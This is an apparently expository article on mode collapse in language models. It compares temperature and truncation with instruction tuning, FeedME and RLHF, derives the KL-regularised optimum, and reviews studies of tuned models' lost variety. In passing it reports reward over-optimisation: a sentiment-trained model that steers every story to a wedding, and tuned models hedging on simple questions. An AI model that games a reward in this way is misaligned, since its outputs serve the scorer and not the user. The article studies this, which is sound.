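| T = 1, no truncation | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 87% | 13% | 0.2% |
| T = 1, nucleus with p = 0.9 | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A lower temperature over-represents the most common world and makes the others rarer, so someone who estimated the chance of a burglary by counting samples would get half the probability the model assigns. Nucleus sampling barely changes the balance between the two common worlds here, but it removes the bear completely, so drawing more samples won't recover it. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts adds a different bias, towards worlds with few wordings. In the A/B example, A is the more likely world, but B ends up more probable after sharpening because A's probability is divided among ten endings.

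Truncation excludes most long texts that people write. If a perfect model's nucleus left out 5% of the probability at every step, only about one human text in 28,000 would stay inside it for 200 tokens. Similar texts with more common words could still be generated, so a rare world may remain possible if common words can describe it. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses its title as the name for the tokens that a writer chooses but the decoding rule excludes, and points out that they can occur even when the model is accurate.

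When the answer is a single token and the temperature is known, a user can undo the effect of temperature. If a model says "yes" in 94% of replies and "no" in 6% at a temperature of 0.5, the ratio is about 16 to 1. The square root of that ratio is 4 to 1, so the original probability of "yes" was about 80%. A user can't undo truncation this way, because a token that never appears could have had any probability below the cutoff.

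## How were text-davinci-002 and its successors trained to answer instead of sample?

Temperature, truncation and beam search use the probabilities a model already has. To make its instruction-tuned models, OpenAI changed those probabilities through further training that made good answers likely. Its base model, davinci, continued whatever text a customer sent, so getting an answer meant writing a prompt that an answer would probably follow. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They wanted models that act on the user's intention, including unstated wishes such as not being misled.

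### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and used their work to turn GPT-3 into a family of models named InstructGPT. The recipe had three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers use its models. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
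2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any response a score.
3. The model from step 1 answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored its answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model in small steps to raise the scores, while a KL penalty at every token kept it close to the model from step 1.

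To train the reward model, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so that nine responses gave 36 comparisons. If labellers preferred response w to response l, and the reward model scored them r_w and r_l, the loss was:

−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The difference between two scores therefore estimates the log-odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a labeller preferring the higher-scoring response about 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 to about 88%.

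In step 1, OpenAI trained the model on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. Passes after the first made the model worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but labellers liked its responses better. So even before reinforcement learning, people preferred a model that matched the distribution of good responses less closely than an earlier version had.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred responses from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the models sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. This training can thus make a model express doubt, but the reward model may learn to reward doubtful wording in general instead of doubt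 about the right claims.

### Three models and two training methods

The models that customers could use did not all follow this recipe. After an early version called davinci-instruct-beta, OpenAI released three main instruction-tuned models of the largest size:

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
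| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with PPO |

FeedME is OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of text, human demonstrations and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It uses the ordinary next-token loss, with no reward model and no PPO. (The similarly named model on OpenAI's *davinci-002* page is a later base model with no instruction training.)

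OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by Scale, which supplied the human feedback, compared it with text-davinci-002. The new model wrote poems that rhymed, which the old one mostly failed to do, and its summaries were about 65% longer. Both models also classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the new model scored 87.2%, slightly below the older model's 91.6%, but without examples it did far better than the older model. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* judged the difference between the two models to be real but modest.

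### The mistaken belief about text-davinci-002

For most of 2022, many researchers thought that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. OpenAI had announced in January that InstructGPT models were the default on its API, and that it had used RLHF to improve them. In a side note that few readers seem to have noticed, OpenAI said that the API versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" training method, which it promised to describe later.

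Mode collapse is a tuned model's tendency to concentrate on a few answers where many would be acceptable. The title of the Conjecture post on mode collapse originally attributed it to RLHF. In November 2022, janus corrected the post after several sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and apologised for helping to spread the error. OpenAI then published an index of its models for researchers, which confirmed the correction and described FeedME.

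The behaviour janus had reported was still real, but PPO could not have caused it directly. RLHF may have influenced it indirectly. Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT team, said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behaviour by imitating them. Text-davinci-002 also started from GPT-3.5, so comparing it with davinci mixes the effects of FeedME with those of a different base model.

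### What training on top-rated answers does

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" half the time, "Probably" 30% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. Labellers give "Yes" the top rating in 10% of cases, "Probably" in 40% and "No" in 5%. Out of 1,000 samples, 50 top ratings go to "Yes", 120 to "Probably" and 10 to "No". A model that learns to match these 180 samples will say "Probably" two-thirds of the time.

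In general, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times its chance of a top rating. If OpenAI sampled from the new model and repeated the process, the same rule would apply again:

| Reply | Original | Chance of top rating | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| "Probably" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| "No" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

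Lowering the original model's temperature would have made "Yes" more common, because "Yes" was already its most probable answer. Training on ratings can change which answer is most probable. It can also make the model give nearly the same answer every time, even when labellers are far from unanimous. "Probably" gets the top rating only 40% of the time, but each round multiplies its odds against "Yes" by 4, the ratio of their chances of getting the top rating.

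If two answers have the same chance of a top rating, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however many rounds of filtering there are. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest such filter, which keeps correct answers and removes wrong ones. It notes that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, the filtered one is closest to the original in KL divergence. So filtering can preserve variety that raters don't mind.

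Supervised fine-tuning also preserves the variety that passes the filter fairly well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this training minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises the model for giving low probability to anything common in the training data and so encourages it to cover all of the top-rated outputs.

The calculation simplifies FeedME. OpenAI mixed in human demonstrations, which can add answers the model would almost never have produced. The sampled outputs came from several models, and OpenAI's publications don't establish how many rounds it ran.

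### Why a reward for single answers cannot ask for a spread

In RLHF, the reward model scores one response at a time. If the language model gives response y a probability of p(y) and its score is r(y), then the expected reward is:

Σ_y p(y) × r(y)

This is a weighted average of the scores, so without a KL penalty no mixture of responses can beat giving the highest-scoring one every time. If several responses tie for the highest score, any mixture of them does equally well.

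For example, suppose users ask a chatbot to toss a coin, and the reward model scores both "Heads" and "Tails" 1. A model that always says "Heads" gets the same average reward as one that says each half the time. If "Heads" scores 1.01 because labellers slightly prefer it, always saying "Heads" becomes the only way to maximize reward. The replies are a good coin toss only if they are balanced over many conversations, but the reward model scores each reply separately.

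OpenAI's labellers saw up to nine responses side by side, so they could have noticed if eight were nearly identical. But the training loss treats each response as having its own score, independent of what else the model might have written. If a labeller prefers an unusual story because the other eight are similar, that preference can only raise that story's score.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call the result distribution collapse. They stress that better rewards would not prevent it, because even if the rewards matched human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, the optimal model would still put all its probability on the texts with the highest reward. They concede that for a translation or a summary one might want only the best output. One might also want only the best output for the 80% claim.

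### What the KL penalty changes

If p₀ is the distribution of the reference model, from which the KL penalty measures the tuned model's distance, training maximises:

J(p) = Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define a new distribution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[p*(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the first formula makes the p₀ terms cancel, leaving:

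J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second costs nothing only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. Dividing p* for one answer by p* for another removes Z and gives the odds between them:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

A reward gap of 0.5 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Suppose the reference model says "Yes" 80 times as often as "Probably", and "Probably" scores 0.5 higher. Ignoring all other replies, the optimum depends on β as follows:

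| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of "Probably" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

If the reward model is accurate and nobody has rescaled its scores, a gap of 0.5 means labellers prefer "Probably" only 62% of the time. With a small β, training can turn this mild preference into a reply the model gives almost every time.

### Approval as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for p* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and p* is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) equals that probability, so p* is the distribution of texts from the reference model given that they are inoffensive.

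Training on top-rated answers follows the same rule. If f is an answer's chance of a top rating and the reward is log f, one round of filtering gives the RLHF optimum at β = 1. After n rounds the weight is fⁿ = exp(n log f), so the result is the optimum at β = 1/n. FeedME and RLHF can therefore have the same target distribution, although they use different training methods and different kinds of feedback.

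On this reading, an RLHF model at β = 1 still samples from the texts that the original model might have written, weighted by how likely people are to approve of them. Smaller values of β are harder to interpret as ordinary learning from evidence. At β = 0.1, the formula counts one rating as if ten independent raters had all given the top rating. In the example above, the odds of "Probably" against "Yes" would be 0.6 × 4¹⁰, or about 629,000 to 1.

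Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works more because of the KL penalty than because of the pursuit of reward. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, while other methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do well. They also credit the penalty with keeping the original model's fluency and variety, though how much variety it keeps depends on the shape of p*.

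### Collapse by construction

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at common settings p* itself has little variety, so a model that solved the training problem perfectly would still collapse. They describe two ways this happens.

The first is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. At a reportedly common penalty weight of β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that started out equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Raising β restores some variety but also leaves more probability on bad answers.

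The second way involves equal rewards, as in mathematics training where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their probabilities keep the ratios they had in the reference model. If one correct solution was a thousand times as likely as another in that model, it remains so at every value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the base model. The formula explains only part of this. Equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio between the two numbers, so the runs that ended with 2 cannot have reached the optimum.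 The training process must have pushed them there, perhaps by amplifying a chance imbalance from early on.

Their remedy, called MARA, raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. It takes the good answer z with the highest reference probability and gives every good answer y this reward:

r(z) + β × (log p₀(z) − log p₀(y))

Putting this into the formula for p* cancels p₀(y), so all the good answers become equally likely. In the integer test, many runs then gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, the better of two MARA versions produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary method it modified and 4.0 for the model before training. However, by one measure of difference in meaning, its answers were no more varied than those from ordinary training and less varied than those from the model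 before training.

### Is the target at fault, or the training?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof uses the same p*, which gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. That is correct, but the probability could be 10⁻⁴³, and nobody will ever see an answer that rare. The two papers agree on the mathematics but mean different things by "collapse".

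Kruszewski and colleagues explain the lost variety differently. When answers are either right or wrong, p* approaches the filtered distribution as β approaches 0, and that distribution keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions. They blame the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ p*), which training minimises. It penalises a model heavily for producing answers outside the target but only lightly for missing part of the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis and recommends other divergences.

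GX-Chen and colleagues respond to this general view by arguing that the choice of divergence matters only when the model can't match the target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks must either cover one peak or straddle both, but a flexible enough model can match both peaks under either divergence.

Real training may well fall short of the target, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what happens then. Suppose training can reach only two models. One gives many kinds of answer and is right 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference. The other gives a few kinds and is right 99% of the time, with a divergence of 5. The narrow model's reward is 0.04 higher and its penalty is 4β larger, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below 0.01. As β shrinks, any gain in accuracy eventually outweighs the lost variety. The paper presents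 this as a qualitative prediction.

Measurements in *ARMOR* (2026) fit the view that training misses part of the distribution. Strengthening the KL penalty sharply reduced the reverse KL divergence from the reference model, but the forward divergence, which grows when the tuned model drops answers that the reference gives, fell much more slowly. The penalty still seems to help. In a theoretical and experimental study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy.

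The two explanations are compatible. A target can be lopsided because the reference model was, and training can then make it more lopsided. Both explanations seem to apply to the integer experiment.

### Rewarding a set of answers

Another approach rewards several answers as a group. Kruszewski and colleagues compare their method with a 2025 method that trains a model to maximise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

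This kind of reward can make sampling the best policy, even for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 80%, and it gets a point if either of two independent replies is right. If it says "yes" with probability q, its expected score is:

0.8 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.2 × [1 − q²]

If the model gives two replies and only one has to be right, always saying "yes" scores 0.80. The maximum is 0.84, which the model reaches by saying "yes" with probability q = 0.8. This is the same 80/20 sampling that does worse than always saying "yes" when each reply counts separately. With three replies, the best q falls to two-thirds, the same as sampling from the 80/20 distribution at a temperature of 2. Varying the replies helps because a second "yes" adds nothing when the first was wrong.

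Other objectives specify how the probability should be spread. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's reward by the probability that the model currently gives it. A rare good answer then gets a larger reward than a common one, and training reaches equilibrium when probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. Two answers with rewards of 3 and 1 would have probabilities of 75% and 25%, since 3/0.75 and 1/0.25 are both 4. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the model near its reference, not to prevent collapse.

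*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes a target distribution over them that gives better answers more probability. In addition to the usual reward for good answers, the method penalises the model for departing from this target. The target covers only the sampled answers, so a good answer that the model almost never gives will rarely benefit.

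Kruszewski and colleagues instead train directly towards the filtered distribution, with a setting that moves between forward and reverse KL divergence. They tested this on a model that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each proof. The model was more likely to prove a theorem in one attempt when the setting was close to reverse divergence. With the setting close to forward divergence, it did worse on single attempts, but given 256 attempts per theorem it proved more theorems than with any other method they tried.

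## Is an instruction-tuned model just a base model at low temperature?

Instruction tuning and low temperature both make a base model's answers less varied. In the discussion of Conjecture's post on mode collapse, one reader suggested that the two effects might be much the same. On this view, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to the answer it would give at temperature 0, because that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. The result would be much like multiplying all the model's logits by a large number. The reader conceded that tuning must do something more, since tuned models avoid some of the failures of decoding at temperature 0.

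The suggestion was a reply to janus, who had found that text-davinci-002 was nearly deterministic even on prompts quite unlike its training data, and suspected a deeper change in how the model worked. Larger logits would be a simpler explanation, because they make a model more certain on every prompt.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose that tuning multiplies every logit by a number c greater than 1. Temperature divides the logits, so the tuned model at a temperature of 1 is the base model at a temperature of 1/c. For any two tokens a and b:

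log [p_tuned(a) / p_tuned(b)] = c × log [p_base(a) / p_base(b)]

This gives four predictions:

- Both models rank the tokens in the same order. As *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out, changing the temperature never changes the most likely answer.
- Greedy decoding produces the same text from both models.
- All log-odds grow by the same factor, on every prompt.
- Sampling the tuned model at a temperature of c restores the base model exactly.

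Training on top-rated outputs doesn't have to work like this. The earlier example of such training shows the difference:

| Reply | Original | Logits tripled | One round of training on top-rated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% | 78% | 28% |
| "Probably" | 30% | 17% | 67% |
| "No" | 20% | 5% | 6% |

Sampling at temperature 3 from the model with tripled logits restores the original 50/30/20 split. No temperature restores it for the model trained on ratings, because "Probably" now ranks first and changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking.

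RLHF would amount to temperature scaling if raters cared only about how typical a response was. Its optimum is proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where p₀ is the reference model's distribution, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reward depended only on typicality, with r(y) = a × log p₀(y), the optimum would be proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + a/β, which is 3 when a = 0.2 and β = 0.1. This sharpens the distribution over whole responses, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) distinguishes from token-level temperature, but the two are identical for one-token answers. Raters also care about accuracy and helpfulness, so the hypothesis could be roughly right only where the best response is also the most typical one.

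### Bugs and random numbers

janus's best-known example is the question "are bugs real?" Even at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies, built on the template "There is no one answer to this question". It often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. The question "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template, while davinci's replies to the bug question varied widely.

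Another reader measured the first word of the reply more carefully. With only "Are bugs real?" as the prompt, text-davinci-002 began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There", which usually led to the template, about 36% of the time. Another 12% of replies began with "Bugs are real." Someone else got the same figures and said the post had made the template seem closer to 90% likely. Asking for a clear and concise answer raised the share of straightforward replies above 95%. The first word therefore varied between samples, but the rest of the reply was nearly certain once that word was chosen, and readers who saw only the template overestimated how often it appeared.

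This example is weak evidence, since a base model with larger logits could behave the same way. Asking for a random number is a better test because it shows how each model ranks the possible answers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci only slightly preferred 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. If davinci ranks 42 above 97, multiplying its logits by a positive factor can't put 97 first. Across all the numbers, janus found no apparent correlation between the two models' rankings.

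Because text-davinci-002 had a different starting point from davinci, janus also tried code-davinci-002, which was more likely to be text-davinci-002's base model. The number predictions from code-davinci-002 were usually very similar to davinci's and also seemed uncorrelated with text-davinci-002's.

The size of the effect also depended on the prompt. Text-davinci-002's top number usually had a probability between 10% and 70%. But when the prompt imitated a Python session that was about to print a random integer, the tuned model's distribution was relatively flat, even flatter than davinci's. janus found collapse most often in questions and instructions, which resemble the training data, and some prompts produced almost as much variety as in a base model. A single factor for all prompts can't account for these differences.

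### Raising the temperature

If tuning only scaled the logits, a high enough temperature would undo it. janus tried this on the bug question. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the samples soon turned into nonsense, but until the first nonsensical token they stayed close to the template.

Suppose, for example, that at some point a tuned model gives the template's next token 99%, ten sensible alternatives 0.1% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens a probability of one ten-billionth each.

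| Temperature | Template's token | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.0005% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 17% | 18% |

At temperature 1.9, the template's token still comes up two times in three, yet only about 2% of 20-token samples would contain no nonsense. A base model might give most of its probability to the sensible alternatives and very little to nonsense, but no temperature gives the tuned model that distribution here. Tuning has brought the probabilities of the sensible alternatives too close to those of the nonsense tokens, so raising the temperature makes both more likely.

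janus also considered removing the most probable tokens. That wouldn't work everywhere, because some tokens deserve their near-certainty, such as the second half of a word. To repair the distribution, one would need to know where the base model was uncertain, and a temperature doesn't contain that information.

The samples in janus's post come from only a few prompts. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a larger and more direct test. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions for a random integer from 0 to 10 until each had given 1,500 valid answers. The distance from a uniform distribution, measured by the χ² statistic, was roughly ten times as large for the tuned models as for the base model, or more. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, a common human choice, and Meta's tuned version gave it most of the time.

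West and Potts then tested whether the tuned models' lower entropy explained the difference. They sampled the 8-billion-parameter versions at temperatures from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.5, and for each tuned model chose the lowest temperature at which its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. All the tuned models were still further from uniform than the base model. Raising the temperature had moved probability to tokens that weren't valid answers instead of spreading it over the numbers. Because the steps were coarse, some tuned models ended up with considerably more entropy than the base model, but that should have made them look more uniform.

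A later paper, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), reports the same limit in other models, including several instruction-tuned ones. The tests covered seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts. Some models already produced fewer valid outputs at 1.5, and at 3 no more than 30% of any model's outputs were valid.

The best temperature also varies from question to question. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports the average Wasserstein distance (how much probability must move, and how far) between a Llama model's answers and a target distribution. It was 0.22 with no adjustment, 0.17 with the best single temperature, and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. This is only indirect evidence about tuning, because the target wasn't a base model's distribution, but it shows that a single temperature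 can correct a model poorly when its errors differ between questions.

Raising the temperature still makes a tuned model's output more varied, though not necessarily in the way the base model's output was. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) reports that going from 0.1 to 1 clearly increased the diversity of responses for every tuning method tested. This contradicts the essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, which claims that temperature is useless for tuned models.

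### Endings that survive edits

janus thought that the strongest evidence lay in how text-davinci-002 behaved over many tokens. After generating a reply to the bug question at a temperature of 0, janus changed some words in the middle and had the model continue from there. A small edit led to almost the same ending, that it is up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus then inserted a claim that some people believe in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model took up the new idea, and its last sentence was still word for word the same as in the original. A further edit finally led to the conclusion that bugs are probably real.

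janus borrowed a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems and called such endings attractors, meaning states that a system returns to after a disturbance. Base models didn't seem to have them, even at low temperatures. Greedy decoding does often drive a base model into a loop, which is also a kind of attractor, but a loop repeats the text that came before it. Text-davinci-002 adjusted to each edit and then found its way back to the same conclusion.

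Janus relays an anecdote about a more extreme case from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a model too hard to score well on a measure of positive sentiment, and its stories all ended in wedding parties, whatever the prompt. In at least one case, the model broke off a story and started a new one about a wedding. Lowering a base model's temperature would not do this unless weddings were already the most likely continuation of most stories.

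One of janus's examples does fit the hypothesis. Given the start of an internet story about a lawyer hired by Google's LaMDA chatbot, text-davinci-002 repeatedly had the narrator leave almost at once. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 post that came out of work at Conjecture, reports giving most of the same story to davinci at a temperature of 0.3. In six of ten samples someone left within a few lines, and three others fell into repetition. The tuned model's behaviour therefore came partly from the base model, which already gave this kind of continuation a high probability.

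### Supervised tuning or RLHF?

The same 2023 post mainly disputed the belief that RLHF causes more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning does. Text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, showed no strong preference for 97, unlike text-davinci-002. The author also compared the entropy of these two models with that of the base model, code-davinci-002, on four random-number prompts. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and on another prompt it had the lowest.

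The author suggested that RLHF's KL penalty might explain this, because two distributions with a small KL divergence must have similar entropies. This is true as the divergence approaches zero, but the author admitted that the bound could be too loose to matter. As calculated earlier, the optimal policy under a weak penalty can put nearly all its probability on one answer.

A commenter replied that anyone who had asked ChatGPT or text-davinci-003 for more than a few poems could see that their range was narrow. Text-davinci-002 could vary the topics and forms of Japanese verse, the commenter said, while text-davinci-003 wrote only sentimental verse like that in greeting cards. The commenter also cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which shows that the tuned model was less well calibrated than the base model. The author added a note accepting this as a case of lower entropy after RLHF.

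The commenter also objected to measuring entropy at a single token, because it can miss the kind of sameness that people notice. If a model chooses among four equally likely words at each of 100 steps, its stories have 200 bits of entropy, but they could still all end in a wedding.

The OpenAI models also differed in ways other than their training method, so they were poor evidence about which method was responsible. West and Potts could compare methods on the same base model because three of their tuned versions came from Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe. One had only supervised fine-tuning. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The full version added reinforcement learning.

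They had the models play rock paper scissors, and a version of hide and seek in which the model hides, against a program that could see the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The safest strategy in both games is to choose at random. These are the win rates minus the loss rates, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
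|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model more predictable, and versions with preference training were more predictable still. When picking a single random number, the version with only supervised tuning came closest to a uniform distribution among the tuned models. So the 2023 post was right that supervised tuning can cause collapse, but its suggestion that RLHF adds nothing further doesn't hold for these models.

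"Supervised fine-tuning" also covers different methods. Training on top-rated model outputs, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, can amplify a mild preference much as RLHF does. Training on varied human demonstrations doesn't involve this selection. The content of the data may therefore matter as much as the algorithm.

### Predicting text and acting

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo, an open model, with versions tuned by RLHF. They first measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, news stories and conversations with chat assistants. The tuned models predicted all nine worse than their base models did, even the conversations, which resemble the material they were tuned for.

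Larger logits alone would have this effect. If "yes" follows a prompt 80% of the time, a calibrated base model has an average loss of 0.72 bits. Tripling its logits raises the probability of "yes" to 98.5% and the loss to 1.22 bits, because the model is much too confident. But more training should easily correct the scale of the logits. Li and colleagues trained both base and tuned models further on each collection, and the tuned ones still did worse.

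They also ran a test that ignores the scale completely. In the Shannon game, a model guesses the missing word in order of probability, and the score is the number of wrong guesses before the right one. Multiplying the logits leaves the order unchanged, so the scores should be identical. Li and colleagues used LAMBADA, a set of story passages with the last word removed:

| Llama 2 | Average wrong guesses | Exactly right |
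|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 7.62 | 68.4% |
| 7B, RLHF | 9.99 | 56.7% |
| 70B, base | 6.18 | 67.6% |
| 70B, RLHF | 8.64 | 66.5% |

Tuning therefore changed the rankings. In the larger model, the first choice was right almost as often as before, and the ranking worsened mostly among the lower choices.

The tuned models' extra certainty also depended on whether they were continuing their own text or human text. On their own text, they gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for base models on either kind of text. On human text, slightly more tokens had a probability above one in a hundred million under the tuned models than under the base models. Lowering the temperature, which multiplies the logits by a factor above 1, can only reduce that number, because it always makes such rare tokens rarer.

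### Anchor spans

Li and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 80 prompts to see how this certainty affects long replies. They used nucleus sampling, with p = 0.9 for the tuned models and p = 0.7 for the base models. They chose these settings because they gave both kinds of model about the same proportion of distinct short phrases. They then aligned the samples with software that biologists use to compare proteins.

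The tuned models reused long passages far more than the base models did. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's samples for a prompt. Li and colleagues define an anchor span as a passage of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same place in at least 20% of the aligned samples. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, the tuned model gave replies that nearly all contained the same anchor spans in the same order, with varied text in between, while the base model's replies shared no such structure.

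This is evidence against the low-temperature view, because making the base model equally repetitive in its short phrases didn't produce the same structure. It isn't an exact test, though, because Li and colleagues narrowed the base model's sampling with nucleus sampling instead of temperature. They also found that the base model was less confident than the tuned one when each continued text it had generated by greedy decoding.

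Li and colleagues think the anchor spans help the model plan. They argue that a model writing hundreds of tokens towards a goal is like an agent whose later actions are partly random. If each of ten later choices has five equally likely outcomes, the agent has almost ten million possible continuations to plan for, while an agent that knows what it will do later has only one. A model that predicts other people's text, however, must keep the true uncertainty about what comes next. They conclude that a model of fixed size must make some trade-off between predicting and acting.

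They support this with a test of Llama 2's internal activations. While the base and tuned versions each generated their own text, a simple linear model used the activations at one position to predict the tokens one to three steps further on. Its predictions were more accurate for the tuned version. Planning could explain this result, but so could the tuned version's text being more predictable.

A larger gap in the argument is that a model can write coherently without giving the same reply each time. It only needs to be predictable within a reply, so it could choose an outline at random and then stick to it, just as a chatbot playing twenty questions can pick an object at random if it writes the choice down. The anchor spans show that the outline hardly varies between samples. Self-predictability alone doesn't explain why, and training that rewards each reply separately is a better explanation.

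Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few models and only one family of tuning methods. Their results show that the models they tested lost predictive ability, but it is a conjecture that all good agents must lose it. In rock paper scissors, nobody can predict the best agent's next move.

### How much variety do tuned models lose?

Random numbers and games have a known ideal distribution, which most requests do not. For these, researchers have to decide what counts as variety.

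West and Potts held poetry contests on four topics. In each contest, people compared five poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and five from each of two tuned versions, for 720 comparisons in all. People judged a base-model poem the most original in all four contests, but never the most pleasant. The poem they preferred came from a tuned model in three contests and from the base model in one. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Four contests are weak evidence, but they suggest why training on people's preferences might unintentionally reduce originality.

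West and Potts also asked for ten random numbers in one reply. The tuned models' overall frequencies became much more even because the models avoided repeats. Their sequences most often had no repeats, whereas a truly random sequence of ten integers from 0 to 10 has none only about once in 650 tries. The base model's sequences usually had three repeats, as random sequences do. Sharpening a base model that draws almost independently and slightly favours 7 would produce more repeats, so the tuned models had instead learned to avoid them.

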